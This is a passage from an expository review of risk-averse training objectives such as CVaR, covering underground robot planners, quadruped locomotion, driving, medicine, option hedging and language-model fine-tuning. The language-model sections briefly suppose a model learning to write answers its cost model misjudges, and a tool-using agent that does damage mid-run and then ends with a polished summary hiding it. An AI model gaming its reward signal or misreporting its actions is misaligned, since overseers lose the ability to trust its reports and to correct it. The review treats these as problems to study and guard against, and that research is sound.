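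The axioms rule out measures that would rank some plans absurdly, but they don't specify which tail level to use. They also can't establish that a robot using CVaR will fail less often than one using the average, so that has to be tested in trials.

### CVaR underground

*STEP* (Fan and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner that uses CVaR to choose routes over rough ground. The robot scans its surroundings with lasers and divides the ground into cells. For each cell, the program combines hazards such as steps, slopes and obstacles into one cost, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The standard deviation is larger where the map is less certain, for instance far from the robot.

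The program assumes that the cost is normally distributed. At tail share $\alpha$, its CVaR is then

$$\mu + \sigma\,\frac{\phi(z_\alpha)}{\alpha},$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. (The paper counts levels the other way, so its 0.9 is $\alpha = 0.1$ here.) The multiplier on $\sigma$ is about 0.2 at $\alpha = 0.9$ and about 1.75 at $\alpha = 0.1$.

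Suppose a distant cell has a mean cost of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Its CVaR is 0.15 at $\alpha = 0.9$ and 0.54 at $\alpha = 0.1$. The planner's maps mark anything above 0.5 as risky, so they mark this cell only at the cautious setting, $\alpha = 0.1$. If the robot moves closer and the standard deviation falls to 0.05, the CVaR at that setting drops to 0.19 and the maps no longer mark the cell.

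This is a very limited use of CVaR. Under the normal assumption, CVaR is just the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the program never estimates a tail from recorded failures. The planner also uses nested risk, which adds up the CVaRs of the cells along a route and so doesn't account for independent errors partly cancelling in the total. Over 100 cells with independent errors of equal size, this makes the allowance for uncertainty ten times what static CVaR would give.

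Fan and colleagues ran 50 simulations with random maps and a goal 8 metres away. At $\alpha = 0.95$ the planner usually chose short paths, and at $\alpha = 0.05$ it made long detours with a lower maximum risk. But they measured risk by the planner's own cost rather than by counting collisions, and the simulations assumed that the robot always knew its position and followed its path exactly.

The physical tests used a wheeled robot in an abandoned subway and a four-legged one in a lava tube. The four-legged robot covered 420 metres in 24 minutes and safely reached every goal it received. An earlier planner without CVaR had often switched back and forth between routes as sensor noise made obstacles appear and disappear. Fan and colleagues don't report how often either planner failed.

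In a longer paper also called *STEP*, Dixit, Fan and colleagues (2023) describe using the planner in the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US competition for robots that explore underground spaces. They report that the robots planned safe paths through six difficult parts of the course, which combined tunnel, urban and cave sections. By then the system could also detect mud and hidden drops, change the robot's gait, and back away from dangerous slopes. No robot ran the same course with CVaR switched off, so the success can't be credited to the risk measure.

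The planner's limit on risk isn't absolute either. If the robot is trapped in ground marked as too dangerous, the planner loosens the limit step by step until it finds a way out. This is sensible, since staying put may end the mission, but it means the planner loosens its limit in some of the most dangerous situations.

### A quadruped that refuses to climb

Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained one policy whose caution an operator can adjust while the robot is walking. They combined PPO with a distributional critic and tried two risk measures, CVaR and the *Wang measure*. The Wang measure replaces the probability $p$ of a loss above any given size with

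$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \beta\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and a positive $\beta$ means caution. At $\beta = 1.5$, delivery policy B's failure probability rises from 0.01 to about 0.20, which gives a risk of 102 minutes. Its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ is almost the same, 100. The difference is that CVaR ignores everything outside the tail, while the Wang measure gives even the best outcomes a little weight, so a program can still learn from success.

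In simulation, the cautious policy walked slowly and descended steep stairs safely on every attempt, but would not climb a 55 cm barrier or step into a deep pit. The risk-seeking policy usually got over the barrier but fell on most attempts at the stairs. Schneider and colleagues also commanded 72 simulated robots on each patch of terrain to walk forward at 1 metre per second. The more cautious robots had fewer early terminations but followed the speed command less closely.

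In this test, the average return, measured with the original rewards, generally rose as policies became more cautious, probably because risky moves often failed and earned little when they worked. The CVaR variant did worst. Schneider and colleagues suggest that its training was less stable because CVaR discards part of the distribution. They trained only one policy per variant, so chance could explain some of the gap.

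The researchers also tried to make the robot cautious by changing its rewards. One version scaled the reward for obeying the speed command by a factor between 0 and 2. When the factor was zero, the robot learned to stop walking. The distributional method earned clearly higher returns than both this version and another that rescaled all the rewards.

For the physical test, the team commanded an ANYmal robot to walk up steps of two heights.

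| Step | Setting | Refused | Failed | Climbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 cm | Cautious | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 27 cm | Neutral | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 27 cm | Risk-seeking | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 41 cm | Cautious | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 41 cm | Neutral | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 41 cm | Risk-seeking | 0 | 7 | 0 |

These counts come from the published percentages, which fit eight attempts per setting on the lower step and seven on the higher one. The paper's text instead gives seven for the lower step and eight for the higher. The paper also reverses the sign of $\beta$ between the method and the hardware results, so anyone using it to set up a robot would need to check which sign makes the policy cautious.

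Caution worked as intended on the 41 cm step. The robot couldn't climb the step on any setting, so refusing gave up no successful climbs and avoided most of the failures. The difference between one failure and seven is too large to be due to chance.

The results on the 27 cm step are less reassuring. The cautious robot failed four times and the neutral robot six times, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 30 percent of the time. In the runs where it tried to climb, the robot failed four times out of six with the cautious setting and three out of eight with the risk-seeking setting. Hesitating halfway up a step may be more dangerous than climbing it quickly, but there were too few trials to tell.

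An operator still has to choose the setting. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (2023) instead automates the choice by switching policies according to the interquartile range of the predicted return, which is the gap between its 25th and 75th percentiles. A wide gap can indicate that the ground is generally unpredictable, but this measure can miss a rare disaster. For example, the gap is zero for policy B, which fails in 1 percent of runs.

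*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) uses a *bandit* method to adapt, which tries several options and chooses the ones that perform well more often. Because a bandit learns from observed results, some failures would have to occur before it could respond to them. It is therefore better suited to frequent slips than to a fall that destroys the robot.

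### An obstacle in one of two places

*Risk-Sensitive Motion Planning using Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Dixit, Ahmadi and Burdick, 2020) compared EVaR with CVaR for avoiding a randomly moving obstacle. In the simulation, the obstacle was in one place with probability 0.75 and in another with probability 0.25. The planner kept the EVaR or CVaR of how deep the path went into the obstacle to at most 0.04. The table gives the percentage of runs with collisions, out of 100 runs per setting, with the risk levels converted to tail shares.

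| Tail share $\alpha$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVaR | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 66 |
| CVaR | 7 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 74 |

Using EVaR led to fewer collisions at every level, as expected, because it is the stricter measure at a given $\alpha$. A fair comparison would match the two measures on path length or cost, which the paper doesn't report.

The result at $\alpha = 0.1$ has a different problem, because there the two measures should give the same limit. CVaR's adversary can multiply the probability of the less likely position by up to 10, which is more than enough to make it certain. EVaR's adversary can also make it certain, because that change has a KL divergence of $\log 4$ (about 1.4) and EVaR allows up to $\log 10$ (about 2.3). Both measures therefore equal the worst case and allow the same paths.

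Something other than the risk measure must explain the gap between 0 and 7 collisions. The planner finds only locally optimal paths, the starting points were random, and both limits allow slight contact with the obstacle. The simulation also checked for collisions only at discrete time steps, so it missed any that happened between steps.

### Driving

The driving game of Greenberg and colleagues contains a rarer hazard. The agent follows another car for 30 seconds and sees that car's position 0.7 seconds late, to simulate reaction time. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car has a 0.2 percent chance of braking hard. The policy trained with their method, CeSoR, avoided accidents by keeping a longer distance and using the accelerator and brake less often than the policy trained for average performance.

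An emergency stop occurs about once every 12.5 minutes of simulated driving, far more often than on most real roads. The designers also knew about this hazard and let the training program make it more frequent. The test therefore shows that a policy can learn to handle a rare, known danger, but it provides little evidence about dangers that nobody put in the simulator.

Hidden road users are one such danger. Suppose that on one pass in 10,000 a child steps out from behind a parked van, and that slowing from 50 to 30 km/h over the last 50 metres would prevent a collision. Slowing down adds 2.4 seconds to the trip. A planner that minimises the average loss will slow down if it assigns a collision a greater loss than 24,000 seconds of delay, or nearly seven hours. For a CVaR planner at $\alpha = 0.01$, the threshold is 240 seconds.

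Both planners slow down with any reasonable penalty for hitting a child. The choice of risk measure matters less here than whether the model includes a child behind the van and how probable that is in the model.

### Medicine

Hau and colleagues list HIV treatment and the timing of liver transplants among the uses of risk-averse learning. The best-known HIV study, by Keramati and colleagues (2020), used simulated patients. Its main result is that an agent that explores optimistically can find a policy with a good CVaR sooner than earlier methods. Optimistic exploration means trying treatments whose effects are still uncertain, which is harmless in a simulator but hard to justify with real patients.

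A good result in such a simulator doesn't establish that patients would have fewer severe outcomes, because the simulator contains only the side effects and drug interactions its designers included.

Patient records avoid this problem but cover only the treatments that doctors chose. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, each with ten treatment decisions, and the doctor's choice matches the new policy at each decision 70 percent of the time. If the matches are independent, the full treatment follows the policy for about 28 patients, because $0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$. The worst 5 percent of outcomes in that group would come from one or two patients.

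Importance sampling can correct for how often doctors chose each treatment, but it can't supply the missing patients. A model of how the disease progresses would let the hospital use records that only partly match, but the answer would then depend on that model.

If doctors gave a strong drug mainly to patients who looked very ill, and the records omit how ill they looked, the drug will appear to cause bad outcomes. A program that minimises CVaR learns most from the worst outcomes, so this error could affect it more than it would affect a program that minimises the average.

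A hospital would need a clinical trial to compare two policies, because it can't treat the same patient twice the way a robotics team can rerun a robot. A trial large enough to detect a difference in average health may still contain too few severe outcomes to compare the tails.

### Trading

Risk measures returned to finance in a new role with *Deep Hedging*, by Buehler, Gonon, Teichmann and Wood (2019). A bank that has sold an option can reduce its risk by trading the underlying shares, which is called *hedging*. If the option pays out $H$, the bank holds $\delta_k$ shares during period $k$, and the share price is $S_k$ at the start of that period, the bank's loss is

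$$X = H - \sum_k \delta_k\,(S_{k+1}-S_k) + C,$$

where $C$ is the cost of trading. A neural network chooses each $\delta_k$ from the information available at the time, and training adjusts the network to minimise a convex risk measure of $X$, such as CVaR or entropic risk. The classical theory of hedging assumes free and continuous trading, whereas this method can include trading costs directly.

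The same calculation also prices the option. The least the bank should charge is the lowest risk it can achieve after selling the option minus the lowest risk it can achieve without selling it. Suppose a contract pays 500 with probability 0.01 and no trade can offset it. At $\alpha = 0.05$, a bank with no other risk should charge at least 100 for the contract, although the expected payout is only 5.

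Buehler and colleagues demonstrated the method on simulated share prices. Pérez Mendoza and Godin's later option-hedging experiment and Moghimi and Ku's trading task were also simulations. In the trading task, static CVaR improved results in the tail but reduced the average return by 60 percent.

Traders have an advantage over doctors in validating a policy, because small orders barely affect the market. A bank placing such orders can replay recorded prices and calculate what any hedging policy would have earned. Replaying prices doesn't work for very large sales, because the sale itself pushes the price down.

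The harder problem is that there is only one price history. Twenty years of daily prices, or about 5,000 observations, contain only 79 non-overlapping hedging periods of 63 trading days. The worst 5 percent is four periods, and one market crash could account for several of them. A bank can simulate as many price paths as it likes, but the size of the simulated tail then depends on the model.

### What the trials can and can't detect

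The studies use different definitions of failure and compare risk-averse policies with different baselines. The table lists the main results.

| Test | Where it ran | Compared with | Change in the tail | Cost in ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEP, random maps | Simulator, 50 runs | A setting close to the average | Lower maximum modelled risk | Longer paths |
| STEP, underground sites | Physical robots | No matched runs | Unknown | Not measured |
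| Quadruped, 41 cm step | Physical robot, 7 attempts per setting | Neutral setting | 1 failure instead of 7 | None, since no setting succeeded |
| Quadruped, 27 cm step | Physical robot, 8 attempts per setting | Neutral setting | 4 failures instead of 6 | None visible |
| Moving obstacle, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Simulator, 100 runs per measure | CVaR instead of EVaR | 0 collisions instead of 7 | Not reported |
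| Car following, $\alpha = 0.01$ | Simulator | Average and standard CVaR training | CVaR cost 28 percent lower | Longer following distance |
| Option hedging, $\alpha = 0.001$ | Simulator | Standard CVaR training | Mean loss on extreme paths 43 percent lower | Almost none on ordinary paths |

Only some of these tests compare a risk measure with the average. The obstacle and hedging tests compare two risk-averse methods with each other. The STEP simulations compare cautious planning with planning based on something close to the average, but they measure risk with the same model used to choose the path.

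There is also little evidence about how risk-averse policies perform when conditions change. The quadruped's caution carried over from the simulator to the physical robot, at least on the higher step. The STEP robots worked in several places that were new to them, but nobody knows whether a planner based on the average would have done worse there. Ying and colleagues found encouraging gains under changed mass and sensor noise, but only in simulated robots.

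No physical test came close to showing that failures were rare enough for a system in daily use, such as a delivery robot. The quadruped failed in a third of its attempts even on the cautious setting. The lava-tube run had no reported failure in 420 metres, but if failures occur independently along the way, that result is still consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as one every 140 metres.

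Simulated driving could more easily provide enough trials to measure rare failures. To show that a car crashes in fewer than one in 100,000 half-minute drives, an engineer needs about 300,000 drives without a crash, or 2,500 hours of driving. Computers can simulate that much driving at a reasonable cost, although the result would apply only to the hazards in the simulator. On the road, the same test would take one car more than three months of driving day and night, and the engineer would have to restart it after any change to the policy.

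None of these studies describes a product or clinical service in regular use that was trained with a tail objective. The competition robots came closest, but they calculated CVaR with a formula for the normal distribution instead of using a policy trained on its worst episodes.

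## What happens when language models are trained on tail outcomes?

Sampling bad outcomes is much easier with language models than with robots, because a developer can have a model answer the same prompt 64 times and look at the worst few answers. Measuring the loss is harder. Anyone can see that a robot has fallen, but whether an answer is harmful is a judgement, and during training another model has to make it.

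### Ordinary training favours the best answers

Developers usually fit a language model to human preferences by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They start from a *reference model*, typically one that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The language model $\pi$ then learns to produce answers with a high score $r$, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

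$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The penalty keeps the text fluent and limits how far the model can exploit mistakes in the reward model.

This is the entropic adversary's problem again, with reward in place of loss and $\theta = 1/\beta$, so the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, also start from this solution. The best achievable value is

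$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

With rewards in the exponent, the extra weight goes to the best outcomes instead of the worst.

Suppose the reference model gives an ordinary answer with reward 0 in 98 percent of cases, an excellent one with reward 5 in 1 percent, and a harmful one with reward −5 in 1 percent. At $\beta = 1$ the best achievable value is 0.90. Raising the excellent answer's reward to 6 increases the value to 1.61, while lowering the harmful answer's reward to −50 changes the value by less than 0.0001.

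Ordinary training still makes the harmful answer rarer. The best policy gives it a probability of about 0.003 percent, and the excellent answer about 60 percent. But this depends on the reward model detecting the harm. If the reward model instead gives the harmful answer a reward of 5 for being thorough, the best policy raises that answer's probability from 1 percent to 38 percent.

Ordinary training is not risk-averse. Its objective averages the trained model's rewards, and the highest value that objective can reach depends mostly on the upper tail of the reference model's rewards.

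*Risk-averse fine-tuning of large language models* (Chaudhary et al., 2024) adds CVaR to this procedure to reduce toxic text. The method ranks sampled answers by reward and updates the model on those with the lowest rewards. It fixes $\alpha$ before training, so a developer who wants a different level has to train another model.

### Four ways to average over prompts and answers

A language model's answers vary in how harmful they are for two reasons. Some prompts are more dangerous than others, and the model may answer the same prompt differently each time. A designer has to decide which variation the tail should cover.

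Suppose two models each receive 100 equally common prompts. A harmful answer has a loss of 100, and any other answer has a loss of 0. The first model always answers one prompt harmfully and never fails on the others. The second has a 1 percent chance of answering each prompt harmfully.

| Measure, $\alpha = 0.05$ | One prompt always fails | Every prompt fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1 | 1 |
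| CVaR over answers to each prompt, averaged over prompts | 1 | 20 |
| CVaR over prompts, using each prompt's average cost | 20 | 1 |
| CVaR over all prompts and answers together | 20 | 20 |

The second row measures bad luck in sampling. It gives no extra weight to a prompt that fails every time, the kind users would share once they found it. The last row covers both problems but doesn't separate them, and it depends on the mix of prompts. If a developer adds 900 harmless prompts on which neither model fails, the value falls from 20 to 2 for both models.

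The choice also affects how the developer collects data. Measuring the tail for a single prompt requires many answers to that prompt, while one or two answers to each of many prompts can be enough to measure the tail across all prompts.

### One model with an adjustable level

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the tail over the answers to each prompt and makes $\alpha$ an input to the model. For each training prompt, the method draws $\alpha$ from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and samples 32 answers. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the tail contains only about three answers. A small second network predicts the VaR for each prompt and $\alpha$, and this prediction serves as the threshold in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula.

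In the main version, the model responds to $\alpha$ through five sets of small adjustments to its attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. A small network converts $\alpha$ into five weights for mixing the sets. This adds about 1 percent to the 70 million parameters of Pythia-70M. Training the model with $\alpha$ written into the prompt as an instruction worked less well.

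Liu and colleagues tested the method on positive film reviews, non-toxic continuations and harmless replies to dangerous requests. They sampled 64 answers per prompt and averaged the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of the scores. The table gives the results for Pythia-70M on the dangerous requests, at levels not used to train the adjustable model. Higher scores mean safer replies. For the trained models, the standard deviation between training runs is about 0.2.

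| Model | $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\alpha = 0.4$ | $\alpha = 0.6$ | $\alpha = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Chaudhary method, trained at 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Chaudhary method, trained at 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Chaudhary method, separate model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Blend of two fixed-level models' outputs | 7.20 | 8.08 | 8.45 | 8.54 |
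| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model nearly matches a separate model for each level, and its setting affects the results. When Liu and colleagues raised the setting from 0.16 to 0.46, the score on the worst 20 percent of answers fell from 8.55 to 6.12.

Blending two models does worse because the blend rarely produces an answer that is unlikely under both. If a cautious model nearly always refuses, a permissive one nearly always complies, and each gives a balanced reply 1 percent of the time, an equal blend gives that reply only about 5 percent of the time.

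The table also gives little reason to train with less caution. The model trained at 0.1 is within 0.1 of the best result at every level, and even at $\alpha = 0.8$ it beats the model trained at 0.9. People usually accept more risk to get more helpful answers, but this task scores only harmfulness. On the film reviews, the more cautious model does score lower. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the model trained at 0.1 scores 0.79 and the one trained at 0.9 scores 0.89, although both figures vary by about 0.25 between runs.

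Liu and colleagues repeated the experiments with Pythia-2.8B, and the dangerous-request experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These results add less support than they seem to. The paper reports 60 scores for the fixed-level models at each Pythia size, and the larger model's score is higher by the same amount within each task: 0.05 for dangerous requests, 0.01 for film reviews and 0.005 for toxicity. Llama's scores differ from Pythia-70M's by 0.11 in 18 of 20 cases and by 0.12 in the other two. The differences should not be this constant when separate training runs vary by 0.2, so the results for the larger models need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

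A user could also misuse an adjustable level. Liu and colleagues recommend that operators in high-stakes fields restrict it to a tested range and log each choice. They leave open how to choose $\alpha$ for a particular use.

### Limiting the whole cost distribution

Safe RLHF, an established method, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. It then uses a Lagrange multiplier to maximise the helpfulness score while limiting the average harm score. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces that limit with a comparison of the distributions of harm scores over all prompts and answers.

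Their goal is *first-order stochastic dominance*, which here means that every quantile of the new model's cost is at or below the same quantile for the reference model. If $Q(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of answers exceed, the constraint is

$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(u)-Q_\pi(u)\big)_+\,du \ge \kappa.$$

The weights $w(u)$ determine which quantiles matter most. If the weights come from a spectral risk measure and no quantile gets worse, meeting the constraint lowers that measure by at least $\kappa$. For training, the program smooths the comparison so that it can calculate a gradient.

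The condition that no quantile gets worse is essential, because the constraint counts only improvements. Suppose every answer from the reference model costs 0, while the new model's answers cost −20 in 95 percent of cases and 100 in the other 5 percent. CVaR weights at $\alpha = 0.1$ average over the worst 10 percent of answers. Half of that tail improves by 20, so the integral is 10. This meets the limit of $\kappa = 10$ that Chittepu and colleagues used, although the CVaR has risen from 0 to 40. They acknowledge the condition and say that deteriorations typically approach zero as training converges, but the constraint doesn't guarantee this.

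Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, was trained three times for each set of weights, with two answers per prompt. On test prompts from BeaverTails, which also supplied the training comparisons, the cost model classified answers as safe or unsafe. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o-mini selected the less harmful of two answers or labeled them a tie.

| Weights | Safe answers, BeaverTails | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses |
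|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF (average limit) | 93% | – | – |
| Uniform | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| VaR | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Before this training, only 55 percent of answers were safe, so most of the gain comes from having any limit on harm. CVaR weights further reduced the share of unsafe answers from 7 to 3 percent. Compared with Safe RLHF, they also lowered the CVaR of the cost but raised its average, which is the trade-off a tail objective should make. The reward model also scored the answers as less helpful. Power and exponential weights had the clearest advantage on HarmBench and were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

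Uniform and VaR weights did not increase the share of safe answers, and VaR and linear weights did not clearly improve the risk measures they target. Across three training runs, the HarmBench rates for some variants have standard deviations of around 10 percentage points. Pairwise comparisons also count a slightly less harmful answer the same as one that avoids a disaster, so they are a poor measure of how severe the worst answers are.

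### Drift from the reference model as the risk

Zhang and colleagues use a risk measure for a different purpose. They build on *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Rearranging the best policy of ordinary RLHF gives the reward that it implies:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

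where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor for prompt $x$. The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when DPO compares them.

Zhang and colleagues add a term that measures how far the new model has drifted from the reference model at each *token*, a word or piece of a word. They apply a nested risk measure, such as CVaR or entropic risk, instead of the average used in an earlier method. On film reviews, dialogue and instruction following, they report a better balance between fitting preferences and limiting drift. "Risk" here means departure from the reference model, so staying close to that model preserves any harmful answers it gives.

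Developers can also control risk without changing the model's parameters. According to Liu and colleagues, *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo and colleagues, 2024) chooses among system prompts by calculating statistical upper bounds on the average loss or the CVaR. These bounds still depend on how well the measured loss reflects harm and whether users' prompts resemble those in the sample.

### Errors in the cost model

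Training on tail outcomes selects the answers with the worst scores. Some of these answers are harmful, and others score badly only because of errors in the cost model.

Suppose 2 percent of a model's answers are harmful, and the cost model flags 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the harmless ones. Flagged answers then make up 6.5 percent of the total, and only about a quarter of them are harmful. If the flagged answers all have the same score, about three quarters of the tail at $\alpha = 0.05$ is harmless. The harmful answers that the cost model misses are outside the tail, so training does nothing extra to discourage them.

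The problem gets worse as the model improves. If training reduces harmful answers to 0.2 percent and the error rates stay the same, only 3 percent of flagged answers are harmful. The model then mostly learns to avoid whatever sets off false alarms, such as a medical term in a reasonable question.

The cost model probably makes errors in the tail, because it learns from comparisons between pairs of answers, which may include few of the most severe answers. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't show whether it ranks severe answers correctly or gives them a high enough cost. The language model also changes during training, and it may learn to write answers that the cost model scores wrongly.

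In one sample from Liu and colleagues, the prompt asks how to poison a boss. At a setting of 0.4, the model refuses, then advises the user to ask the boss for instructions for doing the work. The cost model gives this answer a safety score of 2.75. The answer may not be dangerous, but a score that high is odd for advice that makes no sense.

Liu and colleagues used a second language model, Gemma-4-31B, as a judge, and its scores broadly confirmed the ranking of methods. The ranking therefore depends less on the training score, though two models can make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues suggest having people score a set of answers for each prompt and averaging the worst of those scores. Chittepu and colleagues used the same cost model for training and for the BeaverTails test, so their HarmBench result is more independent evidence than their BeaverTails result.

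### From answers to actions

The experiments above score written answers, but a model that uses tools can also delete files, send messages or spend money. It might do damage partway through a run and finish with a polite, accurate-sounding summary. A cost model that reads only the summary will give this run a low cost, so CVaR at any level will not count it among the worst outcomes.

A useful penalty signal would have to draw on the full record of commands, the limits of what the user had authorised, and the state of the affected files or accounts afterwards. It would also have to distinguish a harmless failed attempt from one that failed only because a safeguard blocked it. If neither were penalised, training would not discourage the model from attempting actions that safeguards block.

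Tools also bring back the difficulty of planning over many steps. When a model gives a single answer, all the randomness after the prompt comes from the model's own sampling. A developer could remove that randomness by always taking the most likely token, although a prompt that leads to harm would then do so every time. But a tool may return an unexpected result even if the model always makes the same choice, so the designer again has to choose between static and nested risk.

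### Hard problems and rare successes

Risk measures can also help a model learn to reason, and there it can make sense to give extra weight to rare successes. Failing to solve a maths problem does no harm during training. If a program can check the answers, one success in 16 attempts may be enough, because the 15 failures only waste computation. When the aim is to prevent harm, rare failures matter more, since one reply that helps someone build a weapon is harmful even if the other 15 are harmless.

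*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a common method for training language models to reason, samples several answers to each problem and rewards the correct ones relative to the group's average. If every answer is wrong, they all receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also argue in *RiskPO* that training to maximize average reward makes the model too confident too early, so it stops trying new approaches.

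Each answer is simply right or wrong, which leaves a risk measure little to work with. Ren and colleagues therefore group five problems into a bundle and count the correct answers. If $Q(u)$ is the score below which a share $u$ of bundles fall, they maximise

$$(1+\omega)\int_0^{0.2}Q(u)\,du + \int_{0.2}^{0.8}Q(u)\,du, \qquad \omega \ge 0.$$

The worst fifth of bundles gets extra weight and the best fifth gets none. Apart from scale, this is a spectral risk measure.

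To measure how varied the answers are, they use *entropy*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. For a small training step of size $k$, the change in entropy is approximately

$$-k\,\text{Cov}\big(\log\pi(y\mid x),\,A(x,y)\big),$$

where $A$ is the credit that training gives an answer. Entropy falls fastest when answers that are already likely get the most credit. Ren and colleagues prove that their objective makes this covariance no larger than training on the average does, under an assumption about how the model's confidence varies with its success.

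They trained a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters. On six hard maths benchmarks, it solved an average of 46.7 percent of problems on the first attempt, compared with 40.4 percent for GRPO and 43.9 percent for DAPO, an improved variant of GRPO. On the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, it solved 33.3 percent, compared with 26.6 percent for DAPO, a difference of two problems. On easier benchmarks, its lead over DAPO was at most one percentage point.

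Bundling accounts for much of the result. Without it, the method averaged 65.8 percent on two easier maths benchmarks, below GRPO's 66.6 percent. Bundles of five problems raised the average to 68.3 percent. Bundling can't help the model work out how to solve a problem it always gets wrong. The scores of bundles containing that problem differ only because of the answers to the other four, so they don't indicate which wrong answer came closest.

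Ren and colleagues also trained a risk-seeking version, which gives extra weight to the best bundles and none to the worst. It was ahead for the first 50 steps on MATH, one of the easier benchmarks. Its entropy then kept falling, and it improved only from 52 to 54 percent, while the risk-averse version improved from 52 to 56 percent.

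## When is a tail objective the wrong tool?

When all of a system's failures are equally bad, a larger penalty on each one can replace CVaR. The right-or-wrong answers that RiskPO had to bundle are one example.

### When every failure costs the same

Suppose a failure costs $L$ and happens with probability $p$, and nothing else varies. For a threshold $\eta$ between 0 and $L$, the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression is

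$$\eta + \frac{p\,(L-\eta)}{\alpha} = \frac{pL}{\alpha} + \left(1-\frac{p}{\alpha}\right)\eta.$$

If $p$ is below $\alpha$, the expression rises with $\eta$, so its minimum is at $\eta = 0$. If $p$ is above $\alpha$, it falls until $\eta = L$. Therefore

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = L\,\min\left(1,\frac{p}{\alpha}\right).$$

While the failure rate $p$ is below $\alpha$, minimising CVaR is the same as minimising $p$, or as minimising an average loss in which each failure counts as $L/\alpha$. Above $\alpha$, reducing failures does not lower CVaR, even if the rate falls from 30 percent to 10 percent at $\alpha = 0.05$.

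*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) derived this formula for classifiers, using a loss of 1 for each misclassified example and 0 for the rest. The deterministic classifier with the lowest error rate therefore also has the lowest CVaR. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) had proved a similar result for a wide family of adversaries that reweight examples. The family includes the KL-limited adversary behind EVaR, so switching from CVaR to EVaR doesn't help.

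In practice, people train classifiers on a smooth substitute for the error rate, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A tail objective does change this kind of training, but Hu and colleagues prove that any solution it reaches is one where ordinary training with a steeper loss could also stop. A steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers, such as mislabelled examples, without generally making it more accurate when conditions change. In regression, where errors vary in size, the steeper loss can help, provided someone removes the outliers first.

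Systems that pick a classifier at random for each prediction are an exception. Zhai and colleagues describe five classifiers, each 90 percent accurate, at least four of which are right on every example. Each classifier alone has a CVaR of 1 at $\alpha = 0.1$. A system that picks one of the five at random for each prediction has an expected loss of at most 0.2 on any example, so its CVaR is 0.2.

Their algorithm builds such a system by training classifiers one after another, giving more weight to examples the earlier ones got wrong. It achieved better tail performance than deterministic training on four benchmark datasets.

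The random system is still wrong on 10 percent of predictions. Its CVaR falls only because the calculation averages over the five classifiers before selecting the worst examples. The CVaR over individual predictions is still 1. Randomising is therefore useful for spreading errors so that they don't always fall on the same people, but it doesn't prevent any.

### When severity varies

A flat penalty per failure stops working when some failures are much worse than others. For example, delivery policy B loses 500 minutes in 1 percent of runs and nothing otherwise, while policy D loses 100 minutes in 3 percent of runs and 6 minutes in the rest.

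| | Policy B | Policy D |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1% | 3% |
| Average loss | 5 | 8.8 |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 100 | 62.4 |

D has the lower CVaR, but no flat penalty for failure would make a program choose it, because B has both the lower average and the lower failure rate. A larger flat penalty only increases B's lead. For the program to choose D, the penalty has to grow with the delay. If the designer triples the weight on every minute lost in a failed run, D scores 14.8, which is slightly better than B's 15.

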